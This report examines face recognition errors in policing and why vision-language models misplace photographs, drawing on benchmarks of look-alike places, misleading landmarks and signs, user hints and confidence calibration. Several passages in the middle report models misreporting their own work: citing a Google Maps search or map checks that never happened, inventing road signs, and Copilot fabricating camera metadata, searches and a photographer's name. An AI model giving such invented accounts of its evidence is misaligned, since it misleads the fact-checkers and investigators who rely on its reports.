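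In September 2023, the facial recognition system at the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Killinger with a man the casino had banned. Killinger had a driving licence in his own name, but the arresting officer suggested that someone at the licensing agency might have helped him get it. When another detective later watched footage of the banned man, she could see that he and Killinger were different people.

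The casino's security director put the system's false positive rate at about 10%, while a former guard said that up to half the alerts during his shifts were wrong. The guard also described as many as a dozen false matches a day that the system scored at 100%, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. Both error rates seem to be shares of alerts, so they aren't comparable with the police figures, which measure false alerts per face scanned.

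The casino has settled with Killinger. The officer has testified that the arrest should never have happened and that the match needed corroboration, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

### What do the police gain, and how do critics respond?

Police value face recognition because it can give them a name when they have only a picture. Besides the New York arrests, the Federation of American Scientists reports that police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. It also describes a tool that uses face recognition to help find child victims of sex trafficking.

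An arrest during London's Croydon pilot led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. London police commissioner Mark Rowley argues that policing will fail if it can't use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026).

The British government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live face recognition searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Ministers nonetheless credit face recognition with catching thousands of dangerous criminals a year. The Metropolitan Police also report a significant fall in crime around Croydon while the fixed cameras were there, but this is weak evidence that the cameras caused the fall without a comparison with similar areas that had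 no cameras.

Critics object to the scale of the scanning as well as to the errors. After the railway trial, which cost more than £320,000, Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said the figures showed that such surveillance doesn't make Londoners safer, according to the group's *Zero success despite extortionate facial recognition rollout*. Fraser Sampson, a former surveillance camera commissioner, accepts that the technology works but thought the trial hadn't been very fruitful. One trial with a single alert isn't enough to judge whether live search is worthwhile elsewhere, and the Croydon results were much better.

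The police have a good case that live alerts are seldom wrong when they use a strict threshold and a limited watchlist. But that record is weak evidence about the accuracy of investigative searches, which led to most of the known wrongful arrests. An inspectorate report suggested that British forces don't collect the data needed to judge how well face recognition works in investigations, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The UK's data protection regulator marked three recommendations as urgent in its audit of the Metropolitan Police, all of them about searches with stored images.

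## Why do geolocation models name the wrong place?

A geolocation model can name the wrong place when one harbour or beach looks like another, much as a face search fails when a stranger looks like the person in the probe. Other location errors, such as those caused by a copy of a famous building or a sign that names a place on another continent, have no close counterpart in face search.

### Places that look alike

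In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Closed-World Image Geolocation*, Di Gisi, Fenza and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google VLM, on a photograph of the harbour in Marzamemi, a Sicilian fishing village. When prompted to reason step by step, the model named Tyre in Lebanon, almost 1,900 km away. When prompted to alternate between observations and deductions, it named a resort in Crete, more than 900 km away.

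The case for Lebanon rested on a flat-roofed building with arches, palm trees, a small harbour with pleasure boats, warm evening light and Peugeot vans. Lebanon and Sicily both have all of these. A clue helps to choose between two places only if it is more common in one of them, so a long list of clues can look far more convincing than it should. Suppose each of the five clues appears in 50% of photographs of Lebanese harbours and 40% of photographs of Sicilian ones. Each clue then favours Lebanon by 1.25 to 1, and all five together by 1.25⁵, or about 3 to 1. Even 3 to 1 is too high, because the calculation treats the clues as independent, while palm trees, flat roofs and warm light occur together all around the Mediterranean.

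Similar-looking places also exist within one city. With step-by-step reasoning, the same model mistook Parco Sempione in Milan for the Giardini Indro Montanelli, another park in Milan, because of a hooded crow and the style of the lampposts. The layout of the pond and the fences would have distinguished the two parks. A benchmark that allows an error of 25 km would count this answer as correct, but the answer is useless to an investigator who needs to know where the photographer stood.

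### Details too small to survive

Players of the game GeoGuessr try to work out where a Google Street View scene is. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) had three of the game's best players, including the 2025 world champion, write down the evidence behind their answers. In one scene, long dashes along the road's edge pointed to Norway rather than Sweden, which uses short ones. In another, black and yellow stripes at the ends of a bridge pointed to Panama. The vision-language models' explanations omitted such details and mostly cited things that filled a large part of the picture.

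Talreja and colleagues suspect that the models lose these details when they shrink the picture, but they didn't test this. It is plausible, because a roadside post 10 cm wide and 30 m away covers only about 7 pixels in a 4,000-pixel-wide photograph taken with a 90° lens. If the software shrinks the photograph to 1,000 pixels wide, the post covers fewer than 2 pixels, too few to show the shape of its reflector. Uploading an enlarged crop of the post with the full picture would keep those pixels.

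Even when a model detects a small detail, it may link that detail too readily to a single country. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered Germany for a scene in Czechia, citing a white post with an orange reflector as the standard German design, although similar posts are found in more than one country.

### A landmark in an unexpected place

Geolocation models can name the wrong place because of landmark bias, in which one conspicuous object outweighs everything else in the picture. *HoloGeo* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a copy of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas and a statue of the Loch Ness Monster in a US town called Newport.

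To measure it, they compare the probabilities a model assigns to places when it sees the whole photograph and when they mask the landmark. Here is a made-up example for Las Vegas:

| What the model sees | Probability of Paris | Probability of Las Vegas |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 80% | 10% |
| Photograph with the tower masked | 5% | 60% |

The tower makes Paris 16 times as probable, and the logarithm of this factor is the *bias intensity*. The tower also changes the odds from 12 to 1 in favour of Las Vegas to 8 to 1 against it, a factor of 96. The logarithm of that factor is the *bias harmfulness*, which is positive when the landmark shifts the odds away from the right answer.

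Zhou and colleagues used these measures to select 3,000 photographs with misleading landmarks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, placed 30.5% of them within 25 km of the correct location. The small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed 16.8% within that distance, and HoloGeo, a version of it trained further to weigh several clues, placed 27.3%.

These low scores don't show how much harm landmarks do in general. The untrained Qwen model scored even lower, 11.5%, on a standard collection of varied web photographs not selected for misleading landmarks. The researchers also chose their 3,000 photographs because the landmark had misled a larger Qwen model, so the set can't show how common such photographs are. The two measures are also difficult to extend to the best commercial models. *GeoContext* (2026) notes that they need a model's output probabilities, which aren't available for models that outsiders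 can use only through a company's interface.

### What does misleading text do?

A sign that reads "Holland" may be in Holland, Michigan, rather than the Netherlands. To test how strongly such text influences a model's answer, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGNPOST-Bench*, made four edited versions of each of 5,111 street scenes and web photographs. They removed the selected text from one version and replaced it in the other three. They then asked 20 VLMs for the coordinates of every version.

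Their score gives 100 points for a perfect answer and falls with distance:

score = 100 × e^(−0.005 × error in km)

An answer that is 139 km off gets 50 points, and one that is 1,000 km off gets less than one. These are the averages over the 20 models:

| Text in the picture | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 47.1 |
| Removed | 37.7 |
| Replaced with other text that fits the place | 44.4 |
| Replaced with unrelated text in another language or script | 30.7 |
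| Replaced with a place name from another continent | 29.9 |

Genuine signs help, since removing them lowers performance by more than nine points. But models do worse with a wrong place name than with no text. The wrong name raised the median error from 282 km with the original text to 1,347 km, and the share of answers more than 2,500 km off from 12% to 32%. The editing can't explain this, because edited text that fitted the place did little damage.

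The unrelated text was nearly as harmful as the false place names. Text that names no place can still imply a location, since a shop sign advertising shoes in a foreign script suggests a foreign country.

False signs misled the models only some of the time. About a third of the scenes contained a false place name that the researchers could find on a map. In those scenes, between 6.5% and 20.1% of a model's answers fell within 50 km of the false place. The false name moved the answer closer to the false place in only about half of the scenes, compared with the version without text, but some of those shifts were very large.

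Warning a model about the problem had mixed results. Li and colleagues asked two older, cheaper models to report any conflict between the text and the rest of the scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 14% of the conflicts without a warning and 49% with one. With the same warning, GPT-4o-mini's share fell from 33% to 19%. Neither model improved at both noticing conflicts and finding the right place.

### Thinly covered regions and changed scenes

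A model trained on few photographs of a region can't learn what distinguishes its towns, so it tends to choose a place that appears more often in its training data. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google Street View has sparse coverage of Russia, China and Africa, and generally less coverage of undeveloped rural areas. Models trained on similar collections will have the same gaps.

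*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents EarthWhere, a benchmark that includes 310 photographs from videos in which people work out a location step by step. The YouTube videos focus on Europe and America, and those from Bilibili, a Chinese site, focus on China. For photographs where the answer was a pair of coordinates, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search came within 1 km on 66% of the YouTube photographs and 6% of the Bilibili ones. It came within 200 km on 85% and 55%, respectively.

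Qian and colleagues attribute the gap to regional bias, which probably explains part of it. But the two sites also have different video makers, and those on Bilibili may choose harder pictures. To separate the two causes, researchers would need photographs from both regions that human experts find equally difficult.

Places also change after a model's training ends, as when owners repaint hotels or shops change hands. There doesn't seem to be a direct measurement of how much this matters, but two versions of the scenes in *SIGNPOST-Bench* resemble a street with new shops. Replacing the signs with other local text lowered the models' scores by less than three points on average, while removing them lowered scores by more than nine. New shop names may therefore matter little if they are in the local language, but rebuilding the whole street could have a much larger effect.

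Street View players face a related problem with ordinary photographs. The experts in the GeoRC study sometimes identified a country from the Street View car or its camera quality, clues that a holiday photograph lacks.

### Do models reason like expert players?

A VLM's explanation often reads much like an expert's. To measure how similar they are, Talreja and colleagues collected 800 expert explanations for 500 scenes and had a language model compare the VLMs' explanations with them, one statement at a time. Precision is the average agreement over the VLM's statements, and recall is the average over the expert's. The F1 score combines the two and is high only if both are high:

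F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Source of the explanation | F1 score (maximum 100) | Right country |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, compared with each other | 56.7 | 90% to 97% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.7 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.2 | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 24.0 | 58% |
| Language model told the place but not shown the picture | 18.1 | not applicable |

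The experts agreed only moderately because a scene usually contains more evidence than anyone needs to locate it. The last row is more troubling because a language model that was not given the picture fabricated evidence from general information about the place, yet its explanations scored only six points lower than those of Llama, which was given the picture.

A model can also give a good explanation for a wrong answer, or a poor one for a right answer. GPT-4.1's explanations came closest to the experts', yet it named the wrong country in 22% of scenes. The F1 score measures agreement with experts rather than truth. The automatic judge also differed from human graders by about 12 points on a typical explanation, though these errors partly cancel out when averaged over 800 explanations.

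Talreja and colleagues observed that VLMs tend to choose a place first and then write reasons for it. Some reasons are uninformative, such as a blue sky with white clouds. Others are made up, such as explanations that described road signs that weren't in the picture or identified buildings as particular industrial complexes in another country.

The explanations also cited tools the models didn't have. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a village scene in Ukraine, but its explanation cited a Google Maps search that never took place as confirmation of the exact location. Di Gisi and colleagues describe an explanation for a Copenhagen street in which each clue is checked against maps and Street View, but the prompt they print provides neither tool.

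An analyst can check the reasons given in these explanations. If a reason mentions a sign, the sign should be visible in the photograph. If it mentions a search, the analyst should be able to repeat it. A failed check doesn't prove the location wrong, but it means that reason doesn't support it.

### Why don't more thinking and searching always help?

Qian and colleagues describe three failures in EarthWhere. GPT-4o used the trees and fencing in the background to answer correctly without web search, but overlooked them and answered incorrectly with it. GLM-4.5V, an open model, correctly identified the territory and the shape of the coastline, then rejected its own conclusion for a reason that contradicted it. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the key features of a scene and made reasonable assumptions, but its search ended before it found the coordinates.

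These are single examples, so they don't show how common the failures are. On average, web search and more reasoning effort helped only in some cases. Web search slightly lowered accuracy when models had to choose a country from four options, and GPT-4o's fell by 13%. In the harder task of naming a street or town, where pictures had more searchable detail, web search raised scores by about 6.5% in relative terms. Moving three OpenAI models from low to medium reasoning effort also helped in that task, but moving them from medium to high didn't.

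Search results can lead a model to replace a good guess with a bad one. After GPT-4o gave its first answer, Jay and colleagues showed it the top ten results from Google Lens, which looks for similar images, and its median error rose from 197 to 368 km. They also report that the share of guesses in the correct country fell from 80% to 4%. So large a drop is hard to reconcile with a median error of 368 km, and part of it may come from how they recorded the answers.

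### The Dutch hotel that moved to France

Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, tests vision-language models on its staff's holiday photographs. In August 2025 it compared 24 models on a set of 25 photographs, minus five it had since published. It scored each answer out of 10, as described in GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*.

One photograph shows a beach hotel in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel just beyond the dunes. Most older models recognised the country but not the town. Many chose Scheveningen, a larger resort that also has a Ferris wheel. That wheel stands on a pier, so the position of the wheel in the photograph should have ruled Scheveningen out. The Thinking and Pro versions of GPT-5 did worse and placed the beach in France. Only Google's AI Mode named Noordwijk.

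The case combines several of the causes above. Dutch and French beaches can look alike, and the wheel draws attention, but the decisive detail is where it stands.

Google AI Mode had the best overall result. GPT-5 did clearly worse than o4-mini-high, the OpenAI model that had won Bellingcat's test two months earlier. For a photograph of a city street with skyscrapers, o4-mini-high had named the right street, while GPT-5 Thinking chose the wrong country. Twenty photographs are too few to rank the models precisely, but enough to show that a newer model isn't always better at this task.

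### How one mistake spoils the date and the author

Fact-checkers usually want to know where and when a photograph was taken, and who took it. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven chatbots ten published news photographs and asked for all three. According to CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*, only 14 of 280 answers (5%) were completely right.

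A photograph from 30 October 2024 shows people in flooded streets in Valencia, Spain. Grok's Deep Research mode identified the licence plate, the architecture and the flood, which all fitted Spain. But it also treated the words "Venice Beach" on someone's shirt as a clue to the location. Because the other clues suggested Europe, it concluded that the photograph showed a flood in Venice, Italy.

With the place wrong, the date was almost certain to be wrong too. Chatbots generally find the date by identifying the event, then look for photographers who covered it. A search for floods in Venice returns the dates of Venetian floods and the names of people who photographed them, which may all be accurate but unrelated to the picture. The chatbots were right about the place more often than the date, and about the date more often than the photographer.

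The chain of errors can also begin with a misidentified person. Most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican in a photograph from May 2025 but mistook the new pope, Leo XIV, for one of his predecessors, usually Francis. As a result, they got the date and photographer wrong even though they had the right place. CJR suggests this may have happened because far more pictures exist of earlier popes. If so, the models were relying on training data that had gone out of date.

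Part of the problem is that most of the chatbots described the photograph in words and then searched for that description. A kitchen in Morocco after the 2023 earthquake and a kitchen in Kharkiv after shelling both fit the words "partially collapsed ceiling", and one chatbot confused them. A conventional reverse image search compares the pictures themselves, and it found the Valencia photograph in news articles that credited the photographer.

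Microsoft's Copilot made up the most elaborate answer. Given a photograph of the earthquake in Myanmar, it produced a report that cited camera metadata, several image searches and US copyright records, and named John Smith as the photographer and Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow as the location. The file was a screenshot and contained no camera metadata.

When a model derives a date and author from a location, their agreement with the location isn't independent confirmation. If the location turns out to be wrong, an analyst should therefore discard the date and author too.

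### Do models of 2026 still make these errors?

Di Gisi and colleagues tested models on private photographs that had never been online, some with identifiable landmarks and some without. Gemini 3 Pro named the exact place 66% of the time and the right country 93% of the time. Llama 4 Scout, an open model, named the exact place 27% of the time and the right country 66% of the time.

The paper describes 100 photographs, mostly from Europe, but nearly every percentage it reports fits a total of 41. For example, 27 correct answers out of 41 is 66%. If the total was 41, the three-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro on exact places is a difference of one photograph.

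Misleading text still causes errors in newer models. In *SIGNPOST-Bench*, a false place name reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 64 to 44, Claude Opus 4.6's from 51 to 34, and GPT-5.4's from 40 to 26. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-4o, which is nearly two years older, on both the original and the false text. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it chose locations near the false place slightly more often, in 8.0% of cases compared with 6.5%.

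Li and colleagues asked the models for only coordinates, without written reasoning, and told them not to refuse. These figures therefore describe quick answers, and newer models may do better when they can reason at length or check a street name online.

There is less evidence on the other causes. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations agreed slightly less with the experts' than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, so weak explanations persisted into that generation. The landmark tests and the comparison of YouTube with Bilibili used older models. The newest models in any of these studies date from early 2026, and companies have released others since.

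### What do blur, fog, noise and cropping do?

Most measurements with damaged images come from systems that match a street or drone photograph to a satellite image of the same place. *MRGeo* (Wu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested street photographs, and *ReLATE* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested drone photographs. The table gives the percentage of photographs for which the right satellite image ranked first. Each figure is for one strong earlier method from each study, averaged over several strengths of damage.

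| Damage to the photograph | Street to satellite (Sample4Geo) | Drone to satellite (QDFL) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| Fog | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 89.2% | 68.4% |
| Motion blur | 89.0% | 64.4% |
| Zoom blur (streaks outward from the centre) | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| Changed contrast | 52.0% | 89.4% |
| JPEG compression | 89.5% | 78.1% |
| Random noise | not tested | 50.0% |

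Accuracy depends heavily on how severe the damage is, which averages don't show. Across all 27 kinds of damage in the drone test, QDFL was right for 85.4% of photographs with mild damage, 66.3% with moderate damage and 44.5% with severe damage. Jiang and colleagues' new method was right for 50.3% of photographs with severe damage.

As with faces, blur mainly destroys fine detail, according to Wu and colleagues. The layout of roads and buildings survives, but many places have similar layouts. Fog and snow can hide the layout too, because they can cover whole regions of the picture.

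These percentages don't generalize to VLMs, or even from one column to the other. Changed contrast nearly halved the hit rate in the street test but did little harm in the drone test. The matching systems in the drone test had trained only on clean images, while VLMs have probably trained on many blurred and badly lit photographs. Every test photograph also had its true counterpart in the satellite collection, as in a mated face search, so the percentages don't measure how the systems handle places the collection doesn't cover.

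The loss of small details probably does carry over, and for a VLM those details include text. Most of the chatbots the Tow Center tested could still read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, so slight blur may do little harm. The closest measurement for unreadable signs comes from *SIGNPOST-Bench*, where removing the text from scenes lowered the models' scores by about nine points. Strong blur would also erase road markings and the shapes of poles, so the real loss is likely to be larger.

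Neither study tested cropping, but Jay and colleagues let GPT-4o turn the camera to see more of each Street View scene. Its median error fell from 226 to 140 km over five guesses. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra attempts, but a wider view can include a sign or road marking that the original frame cut off. People often crop photographs they share online, so it makes sense to look for the uncropped original before asking a model where it was taken.

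## Can a location model's confidence be trusted, and what does a user's hint do to its answer?

A location model gives wrong answers in the same form as right ones, so users need another way to tell them apart, such as asking the model how confident it is. Users can also try to prevent errors by telling the model roughly where they were.

Yifan Zhang and Kai Wang tested both questions in *GeoContext*, published in September 2026. While travelling, one of them had photographed a building and asked a VLM what it was. The model named a more famous building a few hundred metres away. For the study, they tested five VLMs on street photographs they had collected from 109 sites in 30 cities, avoiding the most famous landmarks.

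### What happens when a user says "near X"?

The user's message began "I took this photo near X", where X was a real place 0.5 to 6 km from the site. The model had to name the city, the neighbourhood and the building, and could not answer "unknown". Zhang and Wang converted each answer to coordinates and counted it as right if it was less than 1 km off and more specific than a city.

| Model | No hint | Hint 0.5–1.5 km away | Hint 1.5–3 km away | Hint 3–6 km away |
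|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | about 57% | 62.0% | 49.5% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | about 67% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | about 37% | 46.0% | 29.2% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | about 35% | 46.0% | 23.1% | 24.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 21% | 39.8% | 20.6% | 16.7% |

The no-hint figures are approximate, because they come from subtracting the paper's paired differences from the column beside them.

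Compared with no hint, nearby hints improved the accuracy of four of the five models and lowered Gemini's by about 4 points. Some of the gain was almost automatic, since a model could answer correctly by repeating a hint less than 1 km from the site. Hints from 3 to 6 km away lowered the accuracy of all five models, by about 4 points for Haiku and 23 for Gemini. These distant hints were arguably misleading, since few people in central Paris would describe a place 5 km away as "near", although Zhang and Wang call them true but vague.

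The models repeated the name of the hinted place in about a quarter of their answers, 27.4% for the closest hints and 24.6% for the most distant. The rate also hardly depended on whether people commonly use the place to describe where they are. A model can't work out how far away a place is from its name alone, but it could judge that few people navigate by an obscure museum. Because the models repeated distant hints almost as often as close ones, moving the hint from 0.5 to 6 km away made the typical error 2.8 times as large.

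### Hard sites and easy sites

Zhang and Wang then classed 65 sites as hard, because the models located them less than half the time without a hint, and the other 44 as easy. For every answer given with a hint, they divided its error by the distance from the site to the hint. A model that repeats a hint 2 km from the site is also 2 km off, so the ratio is 1.

| Distance of the hint | Median ratio, hard sites | Median ratio, easy sites |
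|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5 km | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1.5–3 km | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 3–6 km | 0.90 | 0.24 |

The hint strongly influenced the models' answers at hard sites, but only 29.6% of those answers named the hinted place. Zhang and Wang's conclusion that the answer at these sites is the hint holds for the median error, but it overstates how often the models repeated the hint. If 30% of the answers have a ratio of exactly 1 and the others are spread evenly above and below, the median is still 1.00.

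Next, the researchers added a warning that the user might be wrong and that the model should rely mainly on the picture. This raised accuracy from 55.2% to 59.2% at easy sites. At hard sites, accuracy went from 22.6% to 23.0%, which could easily be chance. The models repeated the hint less often in both groups, but at hard sites they had little other information to use. The warning also made answers vaguer, and the share that could be located to a building fell from 27.9% to 24.7%.

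An evidence checklist didn't help at either kind of site. Before answering, three of the models had to describe the road infrastructure, plants, architecture, script and terrain, or write "not visible" for each one they couldn't see. The categories came from expert explanations that Talreja and colleagues had collected. Accuracy didn't change at hard sites and rose by one point at easy ones, again within the range of chance. The models filled in the checklist, although none wrote "not visible" for architecture. The test covered only 18 sites, so it could have missed a small benefit.

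The experiment used English prompts and dense, walkable city centres, so hints may work differently in suburbs or other languages. The division into hard and easy sites is rough, because it rests on the median of only five no-hint answers per site.

Zhang and Wang also found four faults in their own scoring that had together reversed their main result. In one case, the coordinates they used for Paris were 0.76 km from a test site, so an answer of just "Paris" counted as less than 1 km off. Other benchmarks that convert place names to coordinates could have similar faults.

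### Can a model check a claimed location?

In the second task in *GeoContext*, the model sees a photograph and a place name and must answer yes or no to whether the photographer stood within 150 metres of that place, much as a delivery company might check a driver's photograph. It also gives a confidence from 0 to 1. The task used 100 photographs from 90 of the sites and produced 6,270 answers. When the named place was wrong, it was a real place between 150 metres and 6 km away.

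Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted 93.5% of true claims (its hit rate), but it also accepted about 79% of false claims that named a place 150 to 300 metres from the camera (its false-acceptance rate at that distance). Much of its high hit rate therefore came from a tendency to answer yes.

Signal detection theory separates this tendency from the ability to tell true claims from false ones. It assumes that a model's impression of how well a photograph fits a claim varies along a bell curve, with one curve for true claims and another for false ones. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

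d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-acceptance rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, that has a share p of the area below it, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) ≈ 1. After a small correction for sample size, Gemini's two z values are 1.48 and 0.80, so d′ = 1.48 − 0.80 = 0.68. A model with d′ = 0 accepts true and false claims equally often. A model with d′ = 1 and no bias towards yes or no would accept 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones.

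Response bias, c, measures the preference for one answer:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-acceptance rate)]

For Gemini this gives −½ × (1.48 + 0.80) = −1.14. A negative value means a model leans towards answering yes, and a positive value means it leans towards answering no.

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted, 150–300 m | d′, 150–300 m | d′, 3–6 km | False acceptances with confidence of 0.8 or more |
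|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | about 79% | 0.68 | 2.36 | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | about 35% | 0.32 | 1.95 | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.4% | about 26% | 0.51 | 1.13 | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70.4% | about 61% | 0.24 | 1.07 | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | about 72% | 0.22 | 0.82 | 65.0% |

The approximate percentages follow from the paper's values for d′ and c.

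No model reached d′ = 1 when false claims named places 150 to 300 metres away. Gemini first reached it at 300 to 700 metres and Opus at 700 metres to 1.5 km, while Haiku did not reach it even at 3 to 6 km. Opus rejected more than half of the true claims, but it had the second-best sensitivity for distant places because it accepted very few false claims about them. Plain accuracy would not show this, and would also depend on how many false claims the test contained.

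Part of the difficulty may come from the test, which represents each place by a single point. In a large park or museum, that point may be more than 150 metres from the entrance, so someone photographing the street from the gate would count as being somewhere else. The paper gives no human scores, so it's unclear how much better a person could do with the same pictures.

The models did use the photographs. When the researchers replaced the photograph with a street scene from another continent, the models accepted only 5.0% of the claims, compared with 37.7% of false claims in the main test. With a plain grey image, they accepted none. Haiku still accepted 18.1% of the claims when the photographs were swapped, so its other results probably depend little on the picture.

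Before running the test, Zhang and Wang decided to call the result informative if d′ was below 0.5 for the nearest false claims and above 1.5 for the most distant. Pooled over the five models, the values were 0.33 and 1.20, so they report the result as inconclusive. Only Opus met both conditions. The models differed so much that the pooled values are a poor guide to any one of them.

Of all the false acceptances, 83.8% had a confidence of 0.8 or more. Their median confidence was 0.85, compared with 0.95 for correct acceptances. A company that accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would keep most of the mistakes, unless it used Opus. Even with Opus, this cut-off would help only if many of the correct acceptances scored above it, and the published results don't show whether they did.

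Physical evidence can provide a more independent check. *GeoContext* describes a 2018 method by Xiaopeng Li and colleagues that works out the sun's position from a shadow and compares it with the position expected at the claimed time and place. The method flagged 91.5% of falsified photographs. It needs a clear shadow and can't distinguish neighbouring streets, where the sun is in practically the same position.

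### Is an answer given with 90% confidence right 90% of the time?

Stated confidence is calibrated if about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) computes it by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence and comparing accuracy with average confidence in each:

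ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model names a country for each of 100 photographs:

| Stated confidence | Photographs | Right | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points | 7.5 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 15 points | 4.5 points |
| 45% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 10 points | 2.0 points |

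The ECE is 14 points, or 0.14, and 69 of the 100 answers are right. A low ECE alone does not make confidence useful. A model that also gets 69 answers right but gives 69% confidence for every photograph has an ECE of zero, yet its confidence cannot help a user find the 31 wrong answers.

A model can also name the right country but place the photograph far from where it was taken. *TimeSpot* (Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) tested VLMs on photographs with few landmarks or readable signs. The strongest models named the right country for up to 77.6% of the photographs, but their median error was about 893 km. An analyst who needs a street therefore can't rely on a model's confidence in the country.

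The same confidence score can also mean different things from different models. On *GeoGuessBench*, a small online benchmark of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 100% confidence and named the right country 90% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 69% confidence and did so 93% of the time. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the highest confidence and o3 the lowest.

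*GeoGuessBench* lists ECE values from 0.012 to 0.396, but these are hard to interpret. ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's average confidence was 98% and its country accuracy was 95%, so its ECE would be at least 0.03 if a right answer meant the right country. The listed value is 0.012, so the site must count right answers in some other way. It also gives the number of locations as 73 in one place and 100 in another, and it ran each model only once per location.

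Training can improve calibration, at least on tasks other than geolocation. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) trained models to give separate confidence scores for their visual perception and their reasoning. Across 13 benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and logic, this cut a small Qwen model's average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.421 to 0.098.

But a better-calibrated model's confidence may not depend on its written reasons. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes experiments that varied the written analysis that preceded the confidence score. In about 64% to 73% of cases, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's confidence in what it had seen hardly changed. For a version trained with Xiao and colleagues' method, the share was 70% to 79%. If geolocation models behave similarly, a long list of clues followed by "95%" doesn't show that the clues produced the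 95%.

### Is it better to ask several times?

Another sign of a model's certainty is whether it gives the same answer when someone asks again. This check works only if the software adds some randomness to each run, because otherwise the answers will be almost identical even when they are wrong.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares several measures of confidence on general image questions, including the model's stated confidence and agreement among ten answers. Stated confidence was competitive with the other measures only for the strongest model. There is less evidence from geolocation. Most of it concerns whether repeated runs improve the answer, and less of it concerns whether agreement among runs predicts a correct answer.

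In *GeoLocSFT* (2025), a geolocation model produced ten answers for each street photograph, and a language model picked a consensus. The share of answers within 200 km of the true location rose from 15.0% for a single answer to 16.7% for the consensus. Always picking the best of the ten would have given 28.9%. The ten often included a much better answer, but the consensus method usually failed to find it.

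Wei, Hsu and colleagues had more success with a model called DIG in *X Marks the Spot* (2026). DIG starts from random numbers and gradually turns them into a location that fits the photograph, so different starting numbers can lead to different places. The researchers drew 16 locations for each photograph, grouped those within 200 km of each other and took the centre of the largest group. On a set of Flickr photographs, this centre was within 200 km of the right place 61.9% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a single draw.

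Averaging all 16 locations lowered the share to 54.8%. One of the paper's examples, a photograph of a forest track in Québec, shows why. The scene fitted both eastern Canada and southern Scandinavia, and one run ended on the wrong continent. If ten of the 16 locations fell in Québec and six in southern Sweden, their average would lie in the sea near the southern tip of Greenland. An analyst should consider both regions and look for a clue that separates them.

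Wei and colleagues treat agreement among the draws as confidence and disagreement as ambiguity. But the draws can agree on a wrong answer, because they all come from the same trained network. The copy of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas can mislead all of them, much as ten face matchers sometimes agreed on the same wrong man. Disagreement is therefore a better reason to doubt an answer than agreement is to trust it.

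### Maps and circles instead of a single point

Some models give a probability for every part of the world. *Around the World in 80 Timesteps* (2024) introduced a method that does this by turning random points on the globe into likely locations. The method also measures how precisely a photograph can be located. A probability map for the Québec photograph could show two separate regions, which a single predicted point can't.

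These probabilities also reflect where the training photographs come from. The United States supplied 24.9% of the training images in one collection that Wei and colleagues used but 11.4% of the test images. When DIG had no evidence from a photograph, its guesses followed the training collection and so favoured the United States too often for the test set. An analyst whose pictures mostly come from elsewhere would face the same problem.

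A map can also guide a more precise search. *Towards Generative Location Awareness for Disaster Response* (2025) proposes using a probability model to choose an area and then matching the photograph to satellite images within it. If the true place lies outside that area, any match found will be wrong.

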